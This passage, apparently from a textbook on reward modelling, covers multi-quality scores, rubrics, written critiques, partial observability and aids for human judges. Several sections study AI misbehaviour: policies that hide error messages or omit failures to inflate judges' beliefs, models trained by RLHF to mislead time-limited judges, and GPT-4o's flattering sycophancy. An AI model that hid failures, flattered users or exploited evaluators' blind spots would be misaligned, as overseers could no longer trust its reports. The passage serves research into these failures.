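A judge can also give the whole output a separate score for each quality, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer* (2023) contains about 37,000 answers scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Someone who trains on those scores can reward correctness without also rewarding verbosity, which a single verdict doesn't allow.

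*HelpSteer2* (2024) defines each score from 0 to 4 in words. For helpfulness, a 2 means the answer is partly helpful but misses the overall goal of the request, and a 3 means it mostly does what the user wanted. Judges could also tick a box if they were unsure about correctness because they couldn't verify an important claim, which lets developers avoid treating a guess as a verified judgment. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extended the series with preferences across diverse tasks and languages.

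Five scores with five levels each have 3,125 possible combinations, so they can carry up to 11.6 bits of information. In practice they carry far less, because judges don't score the qualities independently. Hosking and colleagues showed this by including answers to a different prompt. Being off topic makes an answer less relevant but no less true, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked these answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their other scores.

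Giving each quality to a different judge would stop one answer from influencing the next. It wouldn't stop a judge's general impression from influencing their answer, because every judge still reads the whole output. It also means several judges have to read each output. Even with one judge per output, asking separate questions costs more than asking for an overall score. Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60p to check a pair of outputs for errors and 30p to give the same pair overall scores.

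The extra questions can also change the overall score. Workers who had just checked for a list of specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than scores from workers who had not seen the list. This may suit a developer who wants judges to care more about accuracy, but one who wants to know what users would notice unprompted should ask for the overall score first or get it from different judges.

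### Rules and rubrics

A rule turns a quality into a yes-or-no question. For a condolence letter, "How accurate is this letter?" becomes "Does the letter give the dead man's name correctly?" The judge knows what to look for, and if the answer is no, the developer knows what went wrong. An expert can also write a *rubric*, a list of such questions for one prompt. A bereavement counsellor might ask whether the letter mentions the death directly, includes one memory, offers specific help and avoids any comparison with other people's losses.

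An expert writes the rubric once, and less expert judges can then apply it to hundreds of letters. This saves a lot of expert time if the main difficulty is knowing what to check, but little if the checking itself requires an expert, as with a drug dose or a legal citation.

Rubrics can also bring back the preference for length. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten things a letter should contain. A 400-word letter that covers nine of them scores higher than a 100-word letter that covers four, so the policy learns to write letters that touch on everything, which a human judge might find exhausting. Rules that subtract points for padding or irrelevance help, but the expert has to think of them in advance, and the software developers in Shankar and colleagues' study discovered many of their criteria only by reading outputs. Lamparth and colleagues note that their analysis of shifting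 biases applies to rubric scores as well as ordinary reward models.

### Who sets the weights?

Training needs one number, so someone has to combine the separate scores. The usual approach is a weighted sum,

$$r = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the score for quality $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. As with the plain question and the story about peeling an orange, different weights can put a different output first. If one letter scores 4 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and another scores 3 and 4, the first wins only when accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight. With an overall verdict the judge decides how much accuracy matters, and with separate scores the developer does.

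The developer can avoid choosing the weights by fitting them to judges' overall scores. But the fitted weights will then reproduce the judges' neglect of some qualities, which separate scores were meant to correct. Hosking and colleagues fitted weights this way and found that factual errors hardly affected the overall score. A reward with those weights would likewise barely penalize factual errors. If the developer has good reason to think that judges underrate accuracy, it makes more sense to set the weight for accuracy by hand and disclose that choice.

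No choice of positive weights fixes a different problem. Consider two letters with scores from 0 to 4 on five qualities.

| | Correct name | Warmth | Clarity | Tact | Length | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Letter B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Letter A is beautifully written but names the wrong man. It has the higher average score, although nobody would send it. The developer could raise the weight on the name score until letter B wins, but then small differences in that score, such as whether the letter uses his full name or his nickname, would outweigh real differences in tact. A wrong name spoils everything else in the letter, and a weighted sum can't represent that. Scoring each letter by its lowest mark ranks this pair correctly, but it ignores improvements to any quality but the worst.

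An output can also fail as a whole when each of its parts is good. For example, a judge may approve each of a letter's six paragraphs separately, even though the letter tells the same anecdote twice. Separate scores are therefore safest when the judge also gives an overall verdict on the same output. If the parts look good but the judge rejects the whole, the developer has found something that the list of qualities doesn't cover.

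### Asking which features mattered

A judge can make an ordinary comparison and then say which features decided it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* develops this idea with imaginary mushrooms that vary in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Someone who chooses a mushroom "for its colour and shape" also implies that its weight didn't matter.

The method assumes that features the judge doesn't mention didn't affect the choice, and uses this to create extra training examples. Suppose the judge prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one and mentions only the colour. The method swaps the weights and adds a second comparison, in which a heavy green mushroom beats a light red one. Together, the two comparisons rule out the explanation that the judge likes light mushrooms. If three features differ and the judge mentions none of them, the method can swap one or more of them in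 seven ways, so one answer yields seven additional comparisons.

The researchers also asked directly which mushroom had the better colour, the better smell and so on, and trained on a weighted mixture of the two losses:

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{whole}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.5. With simulated judges, combining feature questions with swaps produced an accurate reward after fewer comparisons than ordinary RLHF, and the advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. That makes sense, because a judge who rules out five features at once removes much of the uncertainty about which features matter.

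A study with 36 people produced similar results. Twelve people made ordinary comparisons, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve did both and described in words which features mattered. Comparing every feature took longer and was more frustrating than ordinary comparison. The people who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or frustration, although they had the most to do. With only twelve people per group, this is weak evidence that giving reasons adds little time or frustration.

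The researchers also taught participants to apply a formula for a tasty mushroom, rather than asking for their own tastes. The formula was a sum over features, the same form the algorithm assumed. The researchers point out that some preferences don't take this form, since a person may prefer a football to a basketball without having any view on colour, size or bounce.

Condolence letters present two more difficulties. Swapping the tact of two letters is harder than swapping the weight of two mushrooms, because each letter would need rewriting, and the rewrite may change other qualities. It can also be unclear why a judge didn't mention a quality. A judge who rejects a cold letter with the wrong name may mention only the name because it was enough to decide the matter. The algorithm would then treat coldness as irrelevant and add a comparison in which a cold letter with the right name beats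 a warm one with the wrong name. The judge may agree with that preference but never expressed it. It would be safer to ask first, "Would you still choose this letter if it were the colder of the two?"

### Written critiques as a training signal

A written critique lets judges name any fault they notice, even one that isn't on a list, but critiques are hard to turn into a training signal. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) turn judges' critiques into a training signal for *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two answers before choosing between them.

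Developers often train reward models that critique two answers and choose between them using reinforcement learning that rewards only the right choice. Since there are just two choices, a model can choose correctly for a bad reason. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model rates both as factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human judge also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors. The model gets full reward even though its critique missed those errors.

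Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the models' critiques with human ones from the HelpSteer3 data. When the choice was correct, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of the time for a specialised model with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, correct answers almost never came from invalid reasoning, because there are so many wrong answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. These percentages may overstate the problem, because a model can have a good reason that differs from the judge's.

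Their remedy is to give a bonus for the right reasons:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the choice is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the choice is right and the critiques match} \end{cases}$$

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main points from both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the judge also made with the share of the judge's points that the model made. The critiques count as a match if the score exceeds 0.5. If the judge made two points, a model that makes both and adds a third scores 0.8 and gets the bonus, while a model that makes four points, only one of which is the judge's, scores 0.33 and gets no bonus. The score discourages a model from listing every conceivable fault, because points the judge didn't make lower it.

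Comparing critiques with the human judge's made GPT-5 mini's assessments much more accurate. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time with the human critique and only 49% of the time without it.

The 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer 63.4% of the time with the bonus and 61.6% without it, averaged over seven benchmarks. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its scores for the individual benchmarks.) The gain was modest, but accuracy rose on every benchmark. A policy trained against the improved reward model won 52% of comparisons with one trained against the ordinary version, lost 39% and tied the rest. Its answers were also shorter, so the gain didn't come from extra length. AI models judged these comparisons, and no human judges confirmed the result.

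Each training step takes 17% to 26% longer, which is acceptable. Paying people to write the critiques is the greater expense. To reduce it, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the bonus for comparisons without a human critique, and kept updating that model as the reward model changed. Without these predictions, when only comparisons with human critiques could earn a bonus, the reward model did worse than with no bonus at all.

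The bonus also depends on the judge finding the right faults. If a judge criticises a letter's tone but misses that the funeral date is wrong, a reward model whose output mentions only the date gets no bonus, even though the date is the more serious error.

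## What does a reward model learn when judges cannot see or check everything?

A judge who misses a wrong funeral date could have caught it with the family's notes and a few more minutes. Other faults are harder to catch. Suppose an AI agent writes a condolence letter, emails it to the widow and orders flowers, and the judge reads the letter and a closing message that everything went through. The judge is then missing three kinds of information:

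- events that the judge never sees, such as the florist's website rejecting the payment;
- content that the judge sees but lacks the time or skill to check, such as the letter's account of the dead man's career, which comes from forty pages of notes;
- consequences that haven't happened yet, such as how the widow takes the letter.

These are all forms of *partial observability*, which means the judge sees only part of what determines how good an output is. The judge has to guess the rest, and the reward model learns from verdicts that depend on those guesses.

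### The hand in front of the ball

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a case from 2017 in which judges watched video of a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback.

The judges wanted the same thing as the researchers, but on video a hand around a ball can look just like a hand between the ball and the camera. If judges rate the two alike, their judgments give the reward model no basis for scoring them differently, and the policy can learn whichever is easier. More judges watching from the same camera would make the same mistake.

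### Comparing what probably happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF learns from such guesses. The judge gets a view $o$ of the agent's behaviour and assigns a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each course of events $s$ that might lie behind it. The judge then compares expected returns under those beliefs:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o_1)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B(\cdot \mid o_2)}[G(s)]\Big)$$

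Here $G(s)$ is the true return, the total value of what happened. The original also allows judges to vary in how noisy they are. Standard RLHF assumes the judge saw everything, so the policy learns to maximise the return the judge believes it achieved.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software while the judge reads the log. The numbers here are invented. The installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, and a failure with a visible error message is worth −2. The agent can also hide error messages, which makes a failure worth −6, because the user finds out only when they need the program. If the log contains neither a success message nor an error, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. The judge therefore values such a log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

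| Policy | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 | 4 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4 |

Training favours hiding errors, although hiding them is worth only half as much as leaving them visible. Training would stop favouring it if the judge suspected that more than a third of the logs showing no errors hid a failure.

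### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A judge can overestimate or underestimate what happened. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything a policy does, and write $\bar E^+$ for the average overestimate and $\bar E^-$ for the average underestimate. The believed return $J_{\text{obs}}$ of a policy $\pi$ is then its true return $J$ plus the one and minus the other:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

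A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if the judge overestimates its return more and believes its return is higher. In the example, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 2.4. This definition of deception doesn't require intent.

A policy shows *overjustification* relative to another policy if the judge underestimates it less but its true return is lower. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

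As an example of overjustification, suppose a successful installation now leaves no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the judge dislikes reading long logs, so a success with logging is worth only 8. The agent can also skip the installation, which is worth 0 and leaves no message either. The installation still works half the time, and a failure still produces an error message and is worth −2. The table shows how each policy looks to a judge who thinks 20% of silent logs are successes, and to one who thinks 90% are.

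| Policy | True return | Believed return, suspicious judge (20%) | Believed return, trusting judge (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Install with detailed logging | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The suspicious judge gets an agent that writes long logs, which is overjustification, while the trusting judge gets one that skips the installation. Quiet installation is the best policy, but no level of trust makes it look best, because skipping the job looks the same as a successful quiet installation and never produces an error message. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of this example, the agent switched from detailed logging to skipping the installation at roughly the level of trust that the theory predicted.

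They also prove that one of these two faults must occur whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one. The preferred policy has a higher believed return but a lower true return, so by the formula, the judge must overestimate its return more or underestimate it less. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same view. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

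### Would it help to know what the judge believes?

Developers who knew the judge's beliefs could put them into the choice model and look for rewards that explain the judge's answers. Sometimes this is enough to recover the true return, up to the usual constant, as in Lang and colleagues' version of the quiet installation example.

In their version of the error-hiding example, it isn't. When the installation works, the log is the same whether or not the agent had turned on error hiding. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that it had. If $a$ is the value of an ordinary success and $b$ the value of a success with hiding turned on, the judge's answers determine only the average:

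$$0.9a + 0.1b = 10$$

The true values may be $a = b = 10$, but $a = 0$ and $b = 100$ fit equally well, and a policy trained on the second pair would always turn hiding on. More comparisons can't show which pair is right, because a judge with either would give the same answers. Lang and colleagues call what the comparisons leave undetermined the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the rewards that averages to zero under the judge's beliefs, whatever the judge sees.

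As a proof of concept, they trained agents on four versions of the two examples, using a program as the judge, with its beliefs fully known. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. RLHF that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three of the four cases, though they attribute one of the three to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also describe a case where some rewards that fit the judge's answers lead to worse policies than ignoring the problem would. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

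All of this assumes a rational judge, who usually prefers the option with the higher expected return. Lang and colleagues accept that real people aren't like this, and call the assumption optimistic because they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. For example, the theory doesn't account for judges who are swayed by confident answers.

The judge in this theory also doesn't know which policy the agent is following. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would value it correctly on average. In the first example, such a judge would know that an agent with hiding turned on always tries to install the program, so a silent log can only mean a hidden failure, worth −6. Real judges form their expectations from what they have seen. If they learned to read silent logs when the agent rarely hid anything, those expectations become outdated as training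 makes hiding more common.

### Beliefs about features

People don't assign a probability to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré therefore describe a judge's beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties of behaviour that the judge cares about. If $R_k$ is the value the judge places on feature $k$, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the feature is really present, and $\varepsilon_k$ is how strongly the judge believes it is present, then

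$$\text{true return} = \sum_k \lambda_k R_k \qquad \text{judge's score} = \sum_k \varepsilon_k R_k$$

Suppose a judge gives 10 to the clip of the hand in front of the ball, believing the hand has grasped it. Ordinary training assigns the 10 to what the hand actually did. If developers know what the judge believed, they can assign the 10 to grasping instead and give this clip a return of 0.

This version also covers judges who see everything but can't assess it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof. A judge can read every line and still be wrong about whether the proof is correct.

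Ambiguity remains if the judge's beliefs never vary in some respect. Suppose the judge would also mind if the hand scratched the ball, but never believes that it has. Developers then can't tell from the judge's scores how bad a scratch is. If the judge believes that the hand in another clip both grasped and scratched the ball, and gives that clip 7, then a scratch must lower the score by 3. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when no such ambiguity remains. Completeness is guaranteed if developers can reproduce the true features of anything the agent might do by adding and subtracting multiples of the judge's beliefs. Developers can simulate clips to find out what the judge thinks of a situation, much like the synthesised clips in Reddy and colleagues' work.

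The method requires developers to know both what the judge believed and what really happened, but developers who know what happened could often just tell the judge. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs or even their full set of features, so they look for cases where an approximate model is enough. They prove that a different set of features can replace the judge's own if a linear formula that fits the judge's beliefs translates the new features into the judge's. They tentatively propose building such a model by adapting a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose AI model. The work is theoretical and assumes that judges can report their scores as exact numbers.

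### Judges with three minutes to read

A judge who sees everything may still be wrong if they lack time to check it. Suppose 40 of every 100 programs that a model writes contain an obvious error. If judges catch 90% of these errors and approve every correct program, they approve 64 programs. If training then replaces the obvious errors with subtle ones, and judges catch only 20% of those, they approve 92 programs, although 40 of the 100 are still wrong.

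Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF has this effect on real people. They used two tasks with known answers:

- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Judges had the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
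- In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Judges had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The judges were 35 freelancers experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python. They earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

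These judges didn't supply the training data. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on other people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. For the programming task, a program was rewarded if it passed the two easiest of the available tests. This rule imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its results matched a human judge's verdicts nearly as well as two human judges' verdicts matched each other.

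RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right. It changed the judges' verdicts much more.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena comparisons | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
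| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. In the first row, judges choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their error rate also rose far more than their approval did. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, they must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

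Judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from after RLHF, so less effort doesn't explain the rise in their error rates. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues also ran RLHF with a reward for correctness, accuracy improved and judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

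### How far do these results generalise?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and doubt that the effect would be as large in ordinary RLHF. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they couldn't determine whether an answer was right. The policy received only the opening of the passage, which, according to GPT-4o, was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. If the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, the policy can improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

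Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original decline therefore depended partly on the choice of language model or prompt.

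Wen and colleagues said the limits were deliberate, because real evaluation also involves shortened texts and limited information. This is partly right, since a judge with three minutes can't read a long passage carefully either. But that judge can still look up a quotation in the passage, which is impossible for a reward model that isn't given the passage.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human judges. Their result doesn't show that judges would no longer be misled, because a policy can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot. In the programming task, the reward contained some information about correctness because programs had to pass two real tests, but Chandna and colleagues found problems there too. The set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which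 may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two sets of results are consistent if a policy improves its score by any available means. It could score better by being right when the passage was available, but mostly couldn't without it. Real judging tasks lie between these extremes, so neither study shows how large the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

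### Approval before the consequences

Sometimes even an expert with unlimited time to study an output can't judge it properly, because its effects are still to come. A user who asks whether to quit a job can rate the reply immediately, but may not learn whether the advice was good until months later. Having more at stake than a contractor doesn't make the user's rating more accurate if they give it before seeing the results.

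OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Results from the company's standard pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted positively.

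The company was less sure why the model had changed. Its "early assessment" was that each change might have contributed in combination with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so generally. The company did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

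In an earlier and less guarded statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a useful signal could do this. Suppose a supportive reply about quitting a job gets a thumbs-up from 80% of users who rate it, and a candid one from 60%. Fitting a logistic reward to these ratings puts the supportive reply ahead by

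$$\ln(0.8/0.2) - \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.98$$

Suppose the main reward puts the candid reply ahead by 0.5. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid reply still wins by about 0.2, but at a weight of 0.7 the supportive reply wins by about 0.2. More ratings would estimate the 0.98 more precisely, but they wouldn't measure what users think of the advice six months later.

OpenAI's account doesn't prove that delay was the cause. Some users may enjoy flattery and never regret it, and the company gave no figures on how users later felt about the replies they had rated. But the trial, like the ratings, relied heavily on people's reactions soon after reading, so if those reactions were misleading, the trial was likely to confirm the mistake.

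### When is missing information only noise?

Missing information doesn't always reward appearances. Suppose the video of the robot hand is so blurred that judges are wrong about 20% of attempts at random, whether or not the hand grasped the ball. One policy really grasps the ball in 70% of attempts and another in 40%. Judges see a grasp in

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\% \qquad 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 44\%$$

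of attempts. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the better policy still wins. Detecting the smaller gap takes nearly three times as many judgements, so the blur is expensive but doesn't push training in the wrong direction. Lang and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If random errors are the only problem and different events remain distinguishable on average, a judge who reasons correctly about the errors gives answers that determine the true return, up to the usual constant.

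Now suppose a third policy never grasps the ball but always puts the hand in front of it, which judges always mistake for a grasp. It scores 100% and beats the other two. The judges' error now depends on where the policy puts the hand, so training can exploit it.

In terms of the earlier formula, missing information doesn't change the ranking of policies if the average overestimate minus the average underestimate is the same for every policy. If some policies can make that difference larger, they are rewarded for how their outputs appear. For example, a judge's tiredness in the afternoon just adds noise, as long as the time of day is unrelated to the output. But if a judge trusts confident answers, a policy can get a higher reward by sounding confident.

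A policy can influence what judges learn about events it doesn't control. Lang and colleagues describe policies that hide bad luck and give something up to reveal good luck. The agent that orders flowers can't stop the florist's website from failing, but it can leave the failure out of its closing message. If judges assume the order succeeded unless told otherwise, the reward model will favour messages that omit the failure.

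Developers can look for signs that training is exploiting judges' mistakes by thoroughly checking some outputs before and after training. If the missing information only adds noise, judges should approve about the same share of wrong outputs both times. In Wen and colleagues' study, that share rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, as one would expect if training was exploiting the judges' mistakes. Developers can't check consequences that are months away until they happen.

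## What helps judges who lack information?

Developers can try to model what a judge misses and correct for it, but that requires knowing what the judge believed. Giving the judge the missing information is usually simpler. The right aid depends on what is missing. A quoted source helps a judge who can't tell whether a claim is true, and splitting up the task helps one who has no time to read everything. A critique or an opposing argument helps a judge who would otherwise miss a fault. If the judgment depends on consequences that haven't happened yet, developers can simulate them.

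An aid that improves judges' verdicts may not improve the trained model. The reward model may not receive the evidence that the judge used, and the policy may learn to exploit whatever the aid misses. Few of the studies below tested this directly by training one policy with the aid and another without it.

### Evidence shown with the answer

Suppose a model writes a condolence letter from a family's notes, and the letter says that the dead man worked on the railways for thirty years. A judge who doesn't have the notes can only guess whether this is right. If the model attaches the sentence it relied on, the judge can check the claim in a few seconds.

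Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, applied this idea to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a text-only web browser. The model searched, copied out passages and wrote an answer that cited them. Judges then compared two answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read one answer with its sources, and rate how trustworthy the sources are.
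3. Mark how well the sources support each claim, and whether the claim is relevant.
4. Do the same for the other answer.
5. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence.
6. Say which answer is more useful overall.

Nakano and colleagues asked judges to decide whether a claim was *supported*, not whether it was true. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or it was common knowledge. They thought independent research would be too difficult and subjective, and that a clearer question would make judges agree more often.

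The reward model was trained only on the judges' overall verdicts, so most of this careful work went unused. Having the model predict some of the other marks as well didn't significantly improve its accuracy. When Singhal and colleagues later trained their own reward model on the WebGPT comparisons, it learned little beyond a preference for longer answers, even though the judges had checked sources carefully.

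For each question, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and kept the one its reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers 56% of the time over answers written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's. But WebGPT could read the web and GPT-3 couldn't, so comparing them doesn't show how much the sources helped the judges.

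### Supported but false

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, made checking easier still by having their model, GopherCite, support each answer with a quotation. Software forced the quotation to match the web page word for word. Judges marked whether each of two answers was plausible and supported by its quotation, then chose the one they preferred. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, so its scores were based on the same evidence as the judges' choices.

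The best versions gave a plausible and supported answer to 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest reward scores, those figures rose above 90% and 80%.

Menick and colleagues had people assess one set of TruthfulQA answers in two ways. When people could see the quotations, they rated 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When they saw reference answers instead of the quotations, they rated only 22.4% true. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore plausible and supported but false. The original model, without quotations, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, though it was also more likely to give an uninformative answer.

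When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The judges' comments suggest that they knew this wasn't literally true, but the quotation did support it. A correct answer would have been harder to support, because few web pages mention that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

An accurate quotation can also mislead by leaving something out. The family's notes may say on page 3 that the man left the railways in 1994, and on page 30 that he went back a year later. A judge who sees only the quotation from page 3 will approve a letter that gets his career wrong. Because the model chooses what to quote, training rewards it for picking convincing passages, whether or not they are representative. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this. When someone asked whether making a wish in a dream would bring success, WebGPT answered, based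 on an unreliable source, that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

### Splitting a book into sections

To compare two summaries of a novel, a judge would normally have to read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the researchers estimate that this would make each training example more than 50 times as expensive as under their method, which works as follows:

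1. Software cuts the book into short sections.
2. A model summarises each section, using summaries of earlier sections as context.
3. Software joins a group of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

At every level, the judge compares two summaries with the text the model summarised, which is either a section of the book or a set of shorter summaries. So nobody who supplies training data has to read the whole book.

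For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. This test is unusually good because it assessed the trained policy and used judges who had the information the training judges lacked. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones. Wu and colleagues didn't train another policy on the judgments of people who had read whole books, so we don't know how much the splitting reduced quality.

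Splitting a book into parts and summarizing it in levels lets errors pass from lower-level summaries into higher ones. A judge at a higher level checks a summary against the summaries below it, not the book, and so will approve one that accurately repeats an error. Omissions also accumulate: if each of four levels keeps an important event 90% of the time, the event reaches the final summary only 66% of the time. Whole-book summaries scored much lower than summaries at any single level.

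Some information also can't be found in any single section. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A judge who saw only that passage could easily have approved the mistake. Wu and colleagues also worry about missing love or resentment that grows slowly, because each sign is too small to mention in a section summary. Splitting forty pages of family notes into sections would work well for finding dates and jobs, but badly for judging whether the marriage was happy.

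### Critiques written by a model

A judge can have all the information needed to spot a fault and still miss it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out faults in summaries. Judges listed as many faults as they could find, either without help or with up to eight of the model's criticisms on screen, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

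Judges might accept criticisms that sound good but are wrong. To test for this, one study had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Each writer then decided which of the judges' criticisms of their summary were valid.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the model's criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
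| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The judges found many more real faults. The figures imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because judges made more criticisms of every kind. Judges also became stricter, and their average rating of model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

The results were much weaker, however, when judges compared outputs, as they do in standard RLHF. The model's criticisms made comparisons faster, but any gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise. Criticisms written by people produced a significant gain. The accuracy measure may have hidden some of the benefit, because Saunders and colleagues treated the combined verdict of five unassisted judges as correct. A judge who used a criticism to catch something that all five had missed would have counted as wrong.

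### Finding bugs, and inventing them

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, from the GPT-4 family of models. It reviewed computer code, mostly written by ChatGPT. Judging critiques has the same problem as judging code, since a contractor may not know whether an obscure complaint is right. McAleese and colleagues got round this by planting bugs:

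1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program and describes it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Models write several critiques of the altered program.
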